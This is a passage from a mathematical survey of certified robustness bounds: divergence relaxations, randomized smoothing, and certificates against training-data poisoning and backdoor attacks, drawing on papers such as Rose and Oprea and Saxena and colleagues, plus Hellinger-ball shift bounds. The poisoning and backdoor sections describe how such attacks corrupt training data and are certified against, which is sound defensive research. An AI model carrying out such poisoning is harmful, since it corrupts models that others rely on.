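If no single target is the worst for every λ, the analyst can avoid the gap by solving the dual for each target separately and keeping the largest bound. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2026) does this for an attacker who may add or delete up to R training examples. It treats each split of R into additions and deletions as a separate case and certifies against the worst one. There are 101 cases when R is 100, and the computing time grows in proportion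 to R. The paper gives an example in which this method yields a strictly better guarantee than treating all the cases together.

### Every target within a given divergence

An *f-divergence* stands in for the likelihood ratio w when the ratio itself is too complicated to compute. It is

D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(w)],

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(w) = ½|w − 1| gives total variation, w ln w gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, (w − 1)² gives chi-squared, and ½(√w − 1)² gives the squared Hellinger distance.

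In *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences*, Dvijotham and colleagues replace the set of real targets with the set of all distributions whose divergence from P is at most ε, where ε is large enough to include every real target. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) divides this method into two steps. The first is to find ε. It has to be found by hand for each kind of noise and each divergence, which limits the kinds of noise the method can handle. The second is to solve a convex problem that has only a few unknowns, however large the image.

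The problem is small because the classifier's answers divide all the outcomes into a few groups. Take two groups, the errors, with probability a under P, and the correct answers, with probability 1 − a. Let b be the error under the target. The likelihood ratio then averages b/a over the errors and (1 − b)/(1 − a) over the correct answers. Replacing the ratio by its average within each group cannot increase the average of a convex function, so

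a·f(b/a) + (1 − a)·f((1 − b)/(1 − a)) ≤ D_f(Q‖P) ≤ ε.

The certificate is the largest b that satisfies this inequality. It is the exact answer to the relaxed problem, because a target with a constant ratio on each group attains it. Mullhaupt and Peng derive the same inequality as a limit on how well any test can distinguish P from Q.

With more than two classes there are three groups, for the top class, the runner-up and the rest. Let θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ be their shares at the clean input and ζ₁, ζ₂ and ζ₃ their shares at the perturbed one. The problem is to

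minimise ζ₁ − ζ₂ over all non-negative ζ that add up to 1,

subject to D_f(ζ‖θ) ≤ ε.

The prediction is safe if the minimum is positive. An analyst who knows several divergences adds one constraint for each. *CRFL* instead solves the dual problem, which for one divergence has two multipliers, one for the divergence limit and one for the requirement that probabilities add up to 1.

Dvijotham and colleagues also give a version for an analyst who has the whole distribution of φ under P, such as a classifier's confidence scores on noisy copies of an image. For any λ > 0 and any κ, the target average of φ is at most

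κ + λε + E_P[(λf)*(φ − κ)],

where (λf)*(u) is the largest value of uw − λf(w) over w ≥ 0. The expectation is under P, so the analyst can estimate it by sampling. With the chi-squared divergence, the best λ and κ give a + √(Cε), where C is the variance of φ, provided that the worst target has no negative probabilities. This is the variance bound again with the roles reversed, since φ is now fixed and the target varies.

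In the four-outcome example with a source error of 0.10, each divergence gives a different bound:

| What the analyst knows about Q | Value | Bound on target error |
|---|---|---|
| Every probability | | 0.40 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 1.208 | 0.43 |
| KL divergence | 0.456 | 0.47 |
| Total variation | 0.400 | 0.50 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.110 | 0.51 |

The total variation bound is looser by 0.10 because total variation measures how much probability moves but not where. The classifier that errs on all of kind 4 has a target error of 0.40 under the real Q. But the relaxed set contains a distribution that moves 0.4 of probability from the other kinds to kind 4, raising kind 4's probability from 0.1 to 0.5 and the classifier's error to 0.50.

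### The loss in certified radius

For Gaussian noise, every divergence depends only on s = r/σ, the length of the perturbation in units of σ. Suppose the classifier is right on 90% of noisy copies, so a = 0.1. The certified radius is the distance at which the bound b reaches one half.

The error can reach one half only if the total variation, 2Φ(s/2) − 1, is at least 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. At that threshold, Φ(s/2) = 0.7, which gives a radius of 1.05σ.

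The KL divergence is s²/2. Moving the error from 0.1 to 0.5 requires

0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.511,

so the radius is √(2 × 0.511)σ = 1.01σ.

The chi-squared divergence is exp(s²) − 1, and the error reaches one half when this equals 0.4²/(0.1 × 0.9) = 1.78. The radius is again 1.01σ. The agreement is exact for every p, because both conditions simplify to

R = σ√(−ln(4p(1 − p))).

The squared Hellinger distance is 1 − exp(−s²/8). It has to reach 1 − √(0.5 × 0.1) − √(0.5 × 0.9) = 0.106, which gives a shift of 0.94σ.

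The exact radius is 1.28σ, so each of these divergences loses between 18 and 26 per cent of it at p = 0.9. The order changes with p:

| Share right at x | Exact | Total variation | KL or chi-squared | Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25σ | 0.25σ | 0.20σ | 0.20σ |
| 0.9 | 1.28σ | 1.05σ | 1.01σ | 0.94σ |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 1.32σ | 1.80σ | 1.43σ |
| 0.999 | 3.09σ | 1.35σ | 2.35σ | 1.59σ |

The total variation bound is almost exact when the vote is close and loose when it is nearly unanimous. The radius it certifies cannot exceed 1.35σ, because at that distance the total variation is one half, and the bound then allows even a unanimous vote to become a tie. Large certified radii require nearly unanimous votes, so the bound is of little use for certifying them.

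Converting one divergence into another before computing the bound loosens it further. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most √(KL/2), which is s/2 here. At p = 0.9, this gives a radius of 0.80σ, compared with 1.01σ from using KL directly. Mullhaupt and Peng point out that their inequality for KL is tighter than the one that follows from Pinsker's.

### Why hockey-stick divergences lose nothing

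Let H(λ) be the hockey-stick divergence, which is also the largest value of Q(E) − λP(E) over all sets E. The dual bound from the exact problem is then

b ≤ λa + H(λ).

An analyst who knows H(λ) for every λ can choose the best one, and the result is the Neyman-Pearson bound.

Total variation is the case λ = 1, so it is exact only when the worst-case classifier's threshold on the likelihood ratio can be 1. At the exact Gaussian radius, this threshold is 1.03 for p = 0.6, 2.27 for p = 0.9 and about 15 for p = 0.99, which explains why total variation does worse as p rises. Mullhaupt and Peng prove the general condition for a relaxation to be exact, which is that the graph of f must consist of two straight lines that meet at the threshold. KL, chi-squared and Hellinger have curved graphs, so they can be exact only in special cases, such as when the likelihood ratio takes one value on the errors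 and another everywhere else.

No other f-divergence can improve on the hockey-stick family, because each one is a weighted sum of hockey-stick divergences and so mixes the one value the analyst needs with many irrelevant ones. The sum is taken after subtracting 1 − λ from the divergences with λ below 1, and the weight at each λ is the second derivative of f there. Chi-squared weights every λ equally, and KL weights each λ by 1/λ.

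Dvijotham and colleagues show that, once the vote shares are known, the analyst needs only one λ from the family for two classes, and only two for more than two classes, one for the top class and one for the runner-up. Rose and Oprea restate this result for any set of possible targets, using the largest hockey-stick divergence in the set at each λ. For a set, however, the result is exact only if it meets the earlier condition that one target is the worst at every λ. The example with Q and Q′ violates this condition, and the hockey-stick family gives 0.55 there instead of 0.525.

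In 2020, Yang and colleagues considered the full family infeasible in practice. Dvijotham and colleagues used hockey-stick divergences only for Gaussian smoothing, because these divergences are generally harder to estimate. KL and Rényi divergences are easier to compute for many kinds of noise.

### Noise with many independent parts

The *Rényi divergence* of order α is

(1/(α − 1)) · ln E_P[w^α].

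The Rényi divergence of order 2 is ln(1 + χ²), and the limit as the order α approaches 1 is the KL divergence. When an outcome consists of independent parts, its likelihood ratio is the product of the ratios for the parts. The expectation in the Rényi divergence is then also a product, and its logarithm is a sum, so the divergence of the whole is the sum of the divergences of the parts.

Unlike KL divergence, total variation does not add across independent inputs. If two inputs are drawn independently in the four-outcome example, the KL divergence doubles from 0.456 to 0.913, while the total variation rises from 0.4 to 0.50. An analyst who knows only that the total variation is 0.4 for each input can conclude only that it is at most 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 for the pair.

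The difference becomes severe with many parts. Suppose a system takes 100 images with independent Gaussian noise, and an attacker moves each one by 0.1σ. The whole perturbation has length σ and a KL divergence of 100 × 0.1²/2 = 0.5, just below the 0.511 that the attacker needs when p = 0.9, so the KL certificate still holds. The total variation for each image is 0.04. Combining these values gives an upper limit of 0.98, which certifies nothing, while the true total variation is 0.38.

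Rényi divergences still give a smaller radius than the exact one. For Gaussian noise and p = 0.9, the exact radius is 1.28σ, while the best order, about 1.5, gives 1.03σ. Using all the orders together does not increase this.

### Poisoned training data

Certificates for training data are the main application of these rules. AIhub's *generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (2020) explains that smoothing works for any function, not only classifiers. Training followed by prediction is a function of the training set and the test input, so an analyst can smooth it by adding randomness to either. In a *poisoning* attack, the attacker corrupts training examples, and in a *backdoor* attack also alters the test input, for instance by adding a small pattern that the corrupted examples taught the model to recognise.

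Rose and Oprea train each of many networks on a noisy random bag of k examples, drawn with replacement from the n available, and take a majority vote. The n^k possible bags make the likelihood ratio intractable, but the effect of the attack on a bag depends only on how many corrupted examples it contains. Rose and Oprea therefore group the bags by this number, s. For Gaussian noise, if the attacker corrupts m examples and moves each by at most ε_f, the divergence is at most

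Σₛ Pr(s) · δ(ε_f√s/σ),

where Pr(s) is the probability of s corrupted examples in k draws and δ(t) is the divergence between two Gaussians t standard deviations apart. The sum has k + 1 terms in place of n^k.

Suppose an attacker corrupts 300 of MNIST's 60,000 training images, moving each by at most 1, and the analyst uses bags of 100 images and σ = 0.5. About 39 per cent of bags contain a corrupted image. Without noise, every such bag counts in full towards the total variation, which is therefore 0.39. The top class must then lead the runner-up by twice that, 79 percentage points. With noise, the sum gives a total variation of at most 0.28, and a lead of 57 points is enough. But the noise also makes each network less accurate, so the actual lead may shrink too.

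This method has two sources of slack. The first is the divergence relaxation, which Rose and Oprea keep small by using hockey-stick divergences of all orders. They compute these with closed formulas for Gaussian, uniform and label-flipping noise, and by numerical integration for Laplace noise. The second is the grouping formula, which gives the divergence that would hold if the classifier were given the identities of the examples in each bag. The formula is exact when these identities can be determined from the noisy bag, as they can without noise if all the examples are different. In that case the method gives exactly the certificate that Jia and colleagues derived for bagging. It also reproduces the certificates of BagFlip, a 2022 defence with discrete noise. BagFlip's networks don't use the examples' identities, so they may be more robust than either certificate guarantees.

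Rose and Oprea compared their method with RAB, an earlier defence that adds Gaussian noise to the whole training set without bagging. In one backdoor test, the classifier had to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart, and the attacker could move each corrupted image and the test image by up to 1. RAB's certified accuracy was trivial once more than 0.5 per cent of the training set was poisoned, while their method's was still above 45 per cent at 2 per cent. RAB keeps all m corrupted examples, so its noise has to grow with √m. A bag of k examples from a training set of n contains only about mk/n corrupted ones, so the noise has to grow only with √(mk/n).

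The advantage over plain bagging was narrower. Limiting how far the attacker can move each example helped a lot on MNIST when the limit was 1, but at a limit of 2 the certificate was almost the same as for unlimited changes. Adding noise to the labels improved on bagging only for tasks with two classes. On the digits 1 and 7 it gave certificates against attacks on up to 3.5 per cent of the training set, but with ten classes the noise destroyed too much information. The method also takes a lot of computation, since each result required 10,000 networks for MNIST or 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

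### Certificates from differential privacy

A procedure satisfies the standard definition of differential privacy, with parameters ε and δ, if every event B has

P(B) ≤ e^ε Q(B) + δ

whenever P and Q are the output distributions for two data sets that differ in one record. The smallest δ that works for a given ε is the largest hockey-stick divergence between such pairs, with λ = e^ε. Privacy researchers call the whole curve of δ against ε the *privacy profile*. It contains the same information as the dual of the certification problem, and Saxena and colleagues use this connection to turn existing privacy analyses into robustness certificates.

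The connection also lets us combine independent parts without the loss from Rényi divergences. The parts' log-likelihood ratios add up, so the distribution of their sum is a convolution, which can be computed numerically. Every hockey-stick divergence of the whole follows from this distribution. Saxena and colleagues use a public software library from Google that rounds the results so that they remain valid upper bounds.

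Saxena and colleagues apply this to DP-SGD, a training method that limits each example's influence on every update and adds Gaussian noise. Their approach relies on the randomness of the training algorithm, whereas Rose and Oprea randomise the data and make no assumption about the algorithm. For additions and deletions of training examples, the DP-SGD certificate is tight for an analyst who knows only the vote shares. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, Saxena and colleagues report higher certified accuracy than an earlier method by Liu and colleagues that used Rényi divergences. They found that the earlier analysis did not account for how an attack's effect grows with the number of changed examples, so they also compared their results with a corrected version.

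A second application has a formula simple enough to work by hand. *Deep partition aggregation* splits the training set into N parts, trains one network on each and takes a vote. Saxena and colleagues combine it with Gaussian noise on the test image. If an attacker controls R of the N parts, the worst case is that all R networks were voting correctly and now vote wrongly, while the perturbation of the test image acts on the others. For a measured share p of correct votes, the share after a perturbation of length r is at least

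(1 − R/N) · Φ( Φ⁻¹( (p − R/N)/(1 − R/N) ) − r/σ ).

When p = 0.9 and 5 of the 100 parts are corrupted, a perturbation of 0.5σ leaves at least 73.5 per cent of the votes correct, compared with 78.3 per cent when the training data are clean. The corruption reduces the certified radius from 1.28σ to 1.19σ. The networks can also be reused for any number of test images, whereas certifying DP-SGD requires training many models to estimate the vote.

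## Bounds over every target distribution within a Hellinger distance

In randomised smoothing, the analyst knows the possible target distributions and replaces them with a divergence ball only to simplify the calculation. A hospital preparing for next year's patients has no formula for the target distribution Q, so it can only assume that Q will lie within some distance of P.

Weber and colleagues derive their bound for this case from the mean and variance of the loss under P and an upper limit M on the loss.

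### Distributions as unit vectors

The Hellinger distance H between P and Q is given by

H² = ½ ∫ (√p(x) − √q(x))² dx = 1 − ∫ √(p(x)q(x)) dx.

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common.

The second expression has a geometric meaning. If we treat √p and √q as vectors and define the inner product ⟨u, v⟩ as the integral of u(x)v(x), both vectors have length 1 because p and q each integrate to 1. Their inner product, 1 − H², is therefore the cosine of the angle between them. In the four-outcome example, this cosine is √0.04 + √0.06 + √0.06 + √0.04 = 0.890, so H² = 0.110, H = 0.33 and the angle is about 27 degrees.

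Expectations are also inner products, because E_P[f] = ⟨√p, f√p⟩ for any bounded function f. Quantum chemists bound the expected results of physical measurements by comparing vectors of this kind, and Weber and colleagues adapted this method to machine learning.

### The Gram matrix and the bound

Let f = M − ℓ, where ℓ is the loss, so that f is never negative. Write m for its mean under P and V for its variance, which is also the variance of the loss. Let c = 1 − H². The *Gram matrix* lists the inner products of the three vectors √q, √p and f√p:

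| | √q | √p | f√p |
|---|---|---|---|
| √q | 1 | c | t |
| √p | c | 1 | m |
| f√p | t | m | V + m² |

For a given distance, the only unknown entry is t, the integral of f√(pq). The determinant of a Gram matrix is the squared volume of the solid that the vectors span, so it cannot be negative. Expanding it gives

(1 − c²)V − (t − cm)² ≥ 0,

and therefore t ≥ cm − √((1 − c²)V).

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then links t to the target. It gives t² ≤ E_P[f] · E_Q[f], so E_Q[f] is at least t²/m. Replacing t by its lower limit, and f by M − ℓ, gives

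E_Q[ℓ] ≤ M − (cm − √((1 − c²)V))² / m.

For a ball of radius ρ, the analyst sets c = 1 − ρ². This is a compact form of Weber and colleagues' Theorem 2.2, which they write as

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ E_P[ℓ] + 2c√((1 − c²)V) + (1 − c²)(m − V/m).

The bound falls to the measured loss as ρ approaches 0. For small ρ the middle term dominates, so a loss with low variance has a much lower bound.

Squaring the lower limit on t is valid only if that limit is not negative, which requires

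ρ² ≤ 1 − 1/√(1 + m²/V).

Termehchi, Hossain and Woungang (2026), in *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization*, object that this condition restricts the method to small shifts. But the condition excludes only radii for which the same information can't give a useful bound. The bound reaches M at the largest permitted radius, which for a classifier with error a is given by ρ² = 1 − √a, so ρ = 0.83 when a = 0.10. A target made up entirely of the cases that the classifier gets wrong lies at exactly this distance from P, and its error is 1.

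For recurrent networks, Termehchi and colleagues treat the shift as a disturbance added to the inputs. They fit a linear approximation to the network's internal dynamics and calculate how much that approximation can amplify the disturbance. Their method uses details of the network that the black-box bound ignores, but the analyst still has to specify how large the disturbance may be.

### The example, and why the bound exceeds 0.40

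With a source error of 0.10, the mean of f is 0.90 and the variance is 0.09. The two terms in the bracket are 0.890 × 0.90 = 0.801 and √(0.208 × 0.09) = 0.137, so the bound is

1 − (0.801 − 0.137)² / 0.90 = 0.51.

The two-group inequality for f-divergences gave the same number earlier. For the Hellinger distance, it compares two Bernoulli variables, which equal 1 with probabilities 0.10 and b and are otherwise 0. The limit is reached when

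√(0.10b) + √(0.90(1 − b)) = 0.890,

and the larger solution is b = 0.51. In terms of angles, an error of 0.10 is sin²(18.4°). The ball allows a further 27.1 degrees, and sin²(45.6°) is 0.51. Moving the same angle in the other direction passes zero, so the smallest possible target error is 0.

The bound is higher than the 0.40 that follows from knowing Q because the ball contains worse targets. Suppose the classifier errs on every input of kind 4 and no others. The worst target in the ball multiplies the probability of kind 4 by 5.1 and the other three probabilities by 0.54:

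| Outcome | P | Q | Worst target in the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.218 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.163 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.109 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.510 |

Raising kind 4 to 0.40 and shrinking the others in proportion would give H² = 0.065. The real Q has H² = 0.110 because it also moves probability among kinds 1, 2 and 3, where this classifier makes no mistakes.

The bound is tight for errors that are either 0 or 1. For graded losses, it is tight only when no more than the mean, the variance and M are known. For example, if M is 1, the mean is 0.10 and the variance is 0.01, the worst case occurs for a model whose loss is 1 on 1.2 per cent of inputs and 0.089 on the rest. A model with the same mean and variance but a different distribution of losses may have a lower worst-case loss.

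The following bounds all assume a mean loss of 0.10 and a maximum of 1:

| Variance under P | Q known exactly | Any Q within H² = 0.110 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

The bound is 0.29 even when the loss is constant under P, because the ball includes targets with 20.8 per cent of their inputs outside the support of P, and the loss on those inputs could be 1.

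### Tests on large networks

Weber and colleagues computed certificates for EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet, DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, and two language models. BERT classified Yelp reviews, and DeBERTa judged whether one sentence follows from another in the SNLI dataset. The certificates hold with 99 per cent probability over the choice of test data.

They certified the error rate, the Jensen-Shannon loss (a smooth measure of the difference between the predicted class probabilities and the correct label), and AUROC for pairs of classes, such as birds and horses. AUROC is an average over pairs of inputs, one from each class, so shifts in the two classes combine. If each class's distribution moves by a Hellinger distance of at most ρ, the squared distance for the distribution of pairs is at most ρ²(2 − ρ²). For example, a distance of 0.20 for each class becomes 0.28 for pairs.

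A test of how loose the bounds were used 100,000 label shifts on CIFAR-10 and Yelp, generated by removing some or all of a class's examples or by adding unseen classes. Every error rate fell between the certified limits, but there was a clear gap between the error rates and the limits. Random sampling may have missed the worst shifts. The Hellinger ball also includes many distributions that label shift can't produce, such as those where the difficult images within a class are more common.

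The second effect alone can be large. Suppose the four outcomes are classes with error rates of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, and the source error is again 0.10. Under label shift each class keeps its error rate, so the error under Q is 0.15. The worst label shift at the same Hellinger distance gives an error of 0.151, while the general bound is still 0.51.

The certificates looked much tighter for covariate shift on Colored MNIST. Digits 0 to 4 were green and 5 to 9 were red in the training data, and the colours were swapped in the test data. The classifier learned to rely on colour. Weber and colleagues mixed the two datasets, with a share γ from the training distribution, and found that the bound followed the actual error closely.

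This test favours the bound. A classifier that is always right on the training colours and always wrong on the swapped ones has an error of 1 − γ on the mixture. The distance satisfies H² = 1 − √γ, and substituting this distance into the formula with a source error of 0 also gives 1 − γ. This shows that the bound is attainable but gives little information about ordinary shifts.

Weber and colleagues also compared their bound with two certificates based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move. These certificates require smooth models and limits on how quickly the outputs can change, so they used very small networks on two-dimensional data from two Gaussian classes. The shift moved every point by the same vector δ. The Wasserstein distance is then the length of δ, and the Hellinger distance can be calculated from that length with the formula given earlier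 for shifted Gaussian noise.

The Hellinger bound was much tighter than the two Wasserstein certificates. One of the certificates quickly became useless as the shift grew, and both loosened as the networks became wider or deeper. The Hellinger bound hardly changed with network size, because it depends on the network only through the mean and variance of its loss. However, the experiment tested only translations, which are one of many kinds of shift that either ball allows.

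### Groups and certified fairness

Dividing the population into groups lets an analyst exclude many of the worst target distributions in the Hellinger ball. *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2022) does this to study fairness, grouping people by the correct label and by a sensitive attribute such as sex.

Let pᵢ and qᵢ be the shares of group i under P and Q, and let Hᵢ be the Hellinger distance between the two distributions within that group. The overall distance satisfies

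1 − H² = Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ) · (1 − Hᵢ²).

The analyst can therefore treat changes in the sizes of the groups separately from changes within them.

Kang and colleagues consider only target distributions with equal base rates, meaning that the share of people with each label is the same for every value of the sensitive attribute. If kₛ is the share of people with attribute s and r_y is the share with label y, the share with both is kₛr_y. The certificate is the largest average loss over all such targets within distance ρ of the training distribution.

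In the simpler version, which they call *sensitive shifting*, only the group sizes change. The loss within each group then stays at its measured value Eₛ,ᵧ, and the problem is to

maximise Σ kₛr_y Eₛ,ᵧ

subject to Σ √(pₛ,ᵧ kₛr_y) ≥ 1 − ρ²,

where the kₛ and the r_y are non-negative and each set adds up to 1. Kang and colleagues prove that this problem is convex, so a computer can solve it efficiently, and that the certificate is tight.

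In *general shifting*, the distribution within each group may change too. The method applies Weber and colleagues' theorem to each group and divides the possible values of kₛ and r_y into small cells. It solves a convex relaxation in each cell and keeps the largest result. This certificate is looser because it allows for the worst loss distribution with the measured mean and variance in each group, and because the relaxation in each cell loosens it further.

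The experiments used small networks on six datasets, including Adult (incomes), Compas (reoffending) and Law School, and generated 30,000 targets with equal base rates for each certificate. Under sensitive shifting, the bound was usually close to the worst generated result. Under general shifting, it was looser but still informative. Requiring the two values of the sensitive attribute to have similar shares tightened both certificates. On synthetic Gaussian data, the certificate was much tighter than a Wasserstein bound, but the Wasserstein bound also had to cover targets with unequal base rates.

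A certificate may not exist for small ρ. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 70 per cent of one and 30 per cent of the other have a positive label. The nearest target with equal base rates has a quarter of the population in each combination of group and label. Its Hellinger distance is 0.145, so no target with equal base rates lies within a smaller radius, and there is nothing to certify.

The certificate covers only targets with equal base rates across groups, so it does not apply to a hospital where a disease is more common in one group of patients. A low average loss also does not guarantee similar treatment, because a small group can have a high error rate without adding much to the average. Kang and colleagues derive limits on two standard measures of unequal treatment, but those limits require a bound on the error for every combination of group and label. *From Fragile to Certified*,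 a 2025 paper on fairness audits under shift, uses a Wasserstein ball instead of a Hellinger ball.

### Choosing the radius

The main objection to all these certificates is that someone has to supply ρ, and the bound depends heavily on that choice. With a source error of 0.10, the bound is 0.20 for ρ = 0.1, 0.32 for ρ = 0.2 and 0.75 for ρ = 0.5.

Under label shift, the distance has a simple formula:

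H² = 1 − Σ √(p(y)q(y)),

where p(y) and q(y) are the shares of class y. If two equally common classes change to shares of 77 and 23 per cent, H is 0.20. At 90 and 10 per cent it is 0.32, the same as when a previously unseen class makes up 20 per cent of the target.

But an analyst who knows the new class shares and each class's error rate can calculate the target error directly, unless there are new classes. The formula is more useful when the analyst knows only roughly how much the shares might change. Even then, a bound that holds each class's error rate fixed will usually be tighter, as in the example with 0.151 and 0.51.

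Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024) apply the Hellinger bound in *C-RAG* to language models that look up documents before answering. Their loss measures how little the answer overlaps with a reference text. They created shifted test sets by reweighting the examples, so they could calculate the distance exactly. The certified loss stayed above the measured loss and remained informative up to ρ = 0.2. This supports the bound's validity, but a developer facing an unknown future shift has no such weights from which to calculate the distance.

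The analyst can instead estimate the distance. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) develop estimators of the expected future shift for the related task of constructing sets of predictions that contain the right answer with a chosen probability. They prove that the estimators are consistent, meaning they approach the correct value as the data grow. The actual shift could still be much larger than the expected one.

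*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) uses unlabelled data from the target to estimate how the inputs have changed, then places a divergence ball only around the distribution of labels given inputs. The ball no longer has to cover the shift in the inputs, but its radius is still an assumption.

Starting from the acceptable error is sometimes more useful. If a hospital can tolerate an error of 0.25, a classifier with a source error of 0.10 stays within that limit for every shift up to ρ = 0.14. The hospital then has to judge whether a larger shift is plausible. *Finite-Probe Total-Variation Certificates for Finite-Basis Drifting Models* (2026) gives similar advice for an upper bound on total variation computed from samples. It recommends that analysts who cannot justify limits on the parts of the distributions that the model leaves out report how the bound changes with those limits.

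Converting a total variation distance into a Hellinger radius is valid because the squared Hellinger distance is never larger than the total variation, but the conversion loosens the error bound. In the example, the total variation is 0.40. Setting ρ² = 0.40 gives an error bound of 0.90, whereas using the total variation directly gives 0.50.

A radius can also account for sampling error, the difference between P and the test data drawn from it. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) discusses two standard ways to choose the radius of a KL ball. With 1,000 samples, four outcomes and 95 per cent confidence, an always-valid rule gives a radius of 0.031, and a large-sample approximation gives 0.004. With 1,000 outcomes, the always-valid radius rises to 6.9, about 15 times the KL divergence between P and Q in the example. None of these radii allows for a later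 change in the population.

### High-dimensional data

The Hellinger distance is difficult to estimate for images. Weber and colleagues note that under covariate shift the analyst could in principle estimate it from unlabelled inputs, but they call this "largely an open problem" for realistic data. Comparing the samples directly does not work, because two finite samples of continuous data almost never share a value, so the distance between them is 1 even when they come from the same distribution.

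Even the true distance may be too large to be useful. If an input has d independent parts and each shifts by a Hellinger distance h, the total distance satisfies

1 − H² = (1 − h²)^d.

Many tiny shifts can therefore bring H close to 1. Suppose the values in an image have independent Gaussian variation and their means all move by the same small amount. For a source error of 0.10, the bound reaches 1 when the whole shift has a length of about 3.0 standard deviations. This is 0.055 standard deviations per value in a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and 0.008 in a 224 by 224 colour image. Real pixels are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but a slight change in a camera could raise the bound in a similar way without changing any prediction.

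Measuring the shift in only a few features, such as a patient's age and diagnosis, can underestimate H, because discarding information never increases it. The measured distance is enough for a certificate only if the average loss for any given values of those features is the same under P and Q. Otherwise, the target may be further away in ways that the features do not capture.

*Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (2024) places the ball around the distribution of clients in a network, such as hospitals that each have their own data, and bounds the loss when the mix of clients changes. The analyst then has to assume a limit on how much the population of hospitals will change, rather than on how much the distribution of pixels in their scans will change.

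Wasserstein balls also need a radius. *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the analyst either sets it by design or estimates it with a stated confidence. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) warns that a radius chosen from theory can depend on unknown properties of the distribution and be far too cautious for finite samples. It suggests choosing the radius by testing on held-out data or treating it as a design decision.

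## Bounds when the target distribution is known only through moments

When a hospital publishes averages about its patients, the analyst can use them to constrain the target distribution Q instead of guessing a radius around the source distribution P. If the analyst also knows the test function φ from tests on P, the worst case is the distribution with those averages that puts the most probability where the classifier errs.

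Such averages are called *moments*. For a number x, the first moment is the mean of x, the second is the mean of x², and so on. The same method works for the average of any other function.

### The moment problem and its dual

Let g₁, …, g_k be functions with known averages m₁, …, m_k under Q. The *generalised moment problem* maximises E_Q[φ] over all distributions Q with these averages. It is the same linear programme introduced earlier for published statistics.

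For an upper bound, choose numbers c₀, …, c_k such that

c₀ + c₁g₁(x) + … + c_kg_k(x) ≥ φ(x) at every input x.

The left-hand side is a *majorising function*, or majorant, of φ. Averaging both sides over Q gives

E_Q[φ] ≤ c₀ + c₁m₁ + … + c_km_k,

and the right-hand side contains only known numbers. The dual problem is to find the majorant with the lowest average. If there are finitely many inputs and at least one distribution has the published averages, the lowest value equals the exact worst case. The worst Q puts all its probability on inputs where the best majorant touches φ. Some worst Q needs at most k + 1 inputs, however many there are in total.

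In the four-outcome example, suppose the classifier always errs on outcome 4 and never on the others, and the analyst knows only that the mean outcome number under Q is 3. The line (x − 1)/3 equals φ at outcomes 1 and 4 and lies above it at outcomes 2 and 3. The line's average under Q is (3 − 1)/3, so the target error is at most 2/3. A distribution with probability 1/3 on outcome 1 and 2/3 on outcome 4 attains this bound.

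The second moment of Q is 10, which rules that distribution out. The analyst can now use the majorant (x − 1)(x − 2)/6, which is 0, 0, 1/3 and 1 on the four outcomes. Its average under Q is (10 − 9 + 2)/6 = 0.50. The worst Q puts probability 1/2 on each of outcomes 2 and 4.

With the third moment, 35.4, we can compute the target error exactly. The polynomial (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)/6 equals φ on all four outcomes, so the target error is the polynomial's average, 0.40.

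The bounds depend on where the classifier errs. The next table compares four classifiers with a source error of 0.10. Its last column gives the bound for an analyst who knows φ and the chi-squared divergence of Q from P (1.208), but no moments of Q.

| Where the classifier errs | Mean known | First two moments known | First three moments known | Chi-squared divergence known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
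| All of kind 4 | 0.667 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Half of kind 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| A third of kind 2 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.067 | 0.27 |
| A tenth of every kind | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The bound from two moments is smaller than the bound from the divergence for the second and third classifiers, but larger for the first. A divergence limits how much the distribution can change in total, whereas moments limit the directions in which it can change, so either can be more informative.

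### The difficulty with neural networks

The example works because it has only four outcomes and the analyst knows φ on each. With a neural network, the majorant has to lie above φ at every input, including those that no test set contains. Checking this means searching the whole input space for the point where φ exceeds the majorant by the most. Exact verification methods require a similar search and have not scaled to large networks.

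Even an exact solution may be useless, because the target distribution Q can concentrate on misclassified inputs as far as the moments allow. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 1 and 4 and the classifier errs only at 3. Its error is zero under every distribution with a density. But if the analyst knows only that the mean is 3 and the second moment is 10, Q could have half its probability on 3, a sixth on 1 and a third on 4, which gives an error of 0.50.

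The bound tightens slowly as more moments are known. Suppose the first 21 moments of Q match those of the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Q can still have 13.6 per cent of its probability at 0.5, so a classifier that is wrong only at that point has a worst-case error bound of 0.136.

A single misclassified input can add less to the worst-case error when inputs have many dimensions. If the analyst knows the mean and covariance of all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, Q can put at most about 0.03 per cent of its probability on one image at a typical distance from the mean. But an ordinary network misclassifies many images. Suppose changing each colour value by at most one step out of 255 can make the network misclassify any image. The distribution of these altered images has an error of 1, yet the average of each colour value has moved by at most one step. An analyst who knows the averages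 only to within one step cannot rule this distribution out.

### Limiting the likelihood ratio

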